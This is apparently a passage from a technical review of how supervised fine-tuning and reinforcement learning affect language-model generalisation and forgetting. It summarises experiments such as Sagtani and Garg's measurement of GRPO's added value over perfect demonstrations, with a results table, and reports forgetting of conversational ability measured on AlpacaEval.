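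Varying the instructions fixed the problem. In Sokoban, the researchers replaced the four commands with random words in each training example and stated their meanings in the prompt. The SFT model then worked well with commands that were not in its training data. This is strong evidence that the collapse came from the training prompts and not from imitation.

On harder puzzles, with larger grids or a fifth card, SFT on bare answers failed, but it improved when the demonstrations included written reasoning. With both varied prompts and reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks. But the reasoning came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the result shows that the benefits of reinforcement learning can be copied, not that reinforcement learning is unnecessary.

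Later work has mostly moved towards the view that the training data affect how well SFT generalises. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves for a simple model that SFT generalises to solution methods that its data cover well. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering SFT data to narrow the gap with RL in models that read images. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that poor generalisation may reflect bad training conditions rather than an inherent limit of SFT.

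### What is left to gain after perfect demonstrations?

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) measured how much reinforcement learning adds when the demonstrations are as good as possible. Their model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, had to diagnose faults in the training of AI systems. The program that generated the problems also supplied 1,200 perfect answers, and an automatic grader scored the model's answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

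| Training | Hard problems | Problems in changed forms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from SFT. The researchers had decided in advance to test GRPO's effect on the problem types where they expected it to help most. On the hard problems, adding GRPO to SFT raised the score by 0.22 points, where a point is a hundredth of the full score, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.51. On the changed problems it raised the score by 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68, so the gain under shift was detectable but tiny.

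Sagtani and Garg suggest that SFT left few errors that GRPO could learn from. On 95 of the 160 hard problems that the SFT model hadn't fully solved, its three test answers all got the same score, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal scores.

The reinforcement learning was also brief. Its 60 steps of 16 problems each covered 960 problems, less than one pass over the training set, while SFT made two passes. The researchers ran each kind of training only once, and their intervals don't include the variation between runs, which could easily be larger than a third of a point. Human demonstrations are rarely perfect, so they would usually leave more room for improvement.

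### From checkable answers to human preferences

Of the experiments on generalisation and forgetting described here, only the one by Kirk and colleagues trained models with RLHF on human preferences. RLHF's advantage grew clearly under only one of the shifts they tested, so their results support a more modest claim than Lambert's statement that RLHF generalises "far better across domains" than instruction fine-tuning.

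The explanation for reduced forgetting may not fully apply to RLHF, because it depends on different answers getting the same reward. When A and B both score 1, reinforcement learning doesn't push the model away from the likelier answer. But a reward model rarely gives two answers the same score. If it scores B slightly higher, a model trained without a KL penalty would in principle end up writing only B, which would put it 2.30 from the starting model, as far as the imitator. Removing the penalty did little harm in most of Chen and colleagues' runs, but it could do much more harm in RLHF.

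Models can forget abilities that people value in conversation. Chen and colleagues tested their models on AlpacaEval after training them on other tasks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model began with a win rate of 41.6% against GPT-4. After SFT on exam questions it won 11.6% of the time, and after SFT on arithmetic puzzles 0%. After reinforcement learning on the same tasks, it won 41.2% and 42.0% of the time, respectively. Similarly, *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that scores for helpfulness and safety fell as fine-tuning on arithmetic moved models further from their starting point, though they fell less in larger models.

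These results concern how learning something else affects a model's conversation, but RLHF itself can also damage other abilities. According to Chen and colleagues, the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants reported forgetting after reinforcement learning on human preferences, even though both trained the model on its own answers.
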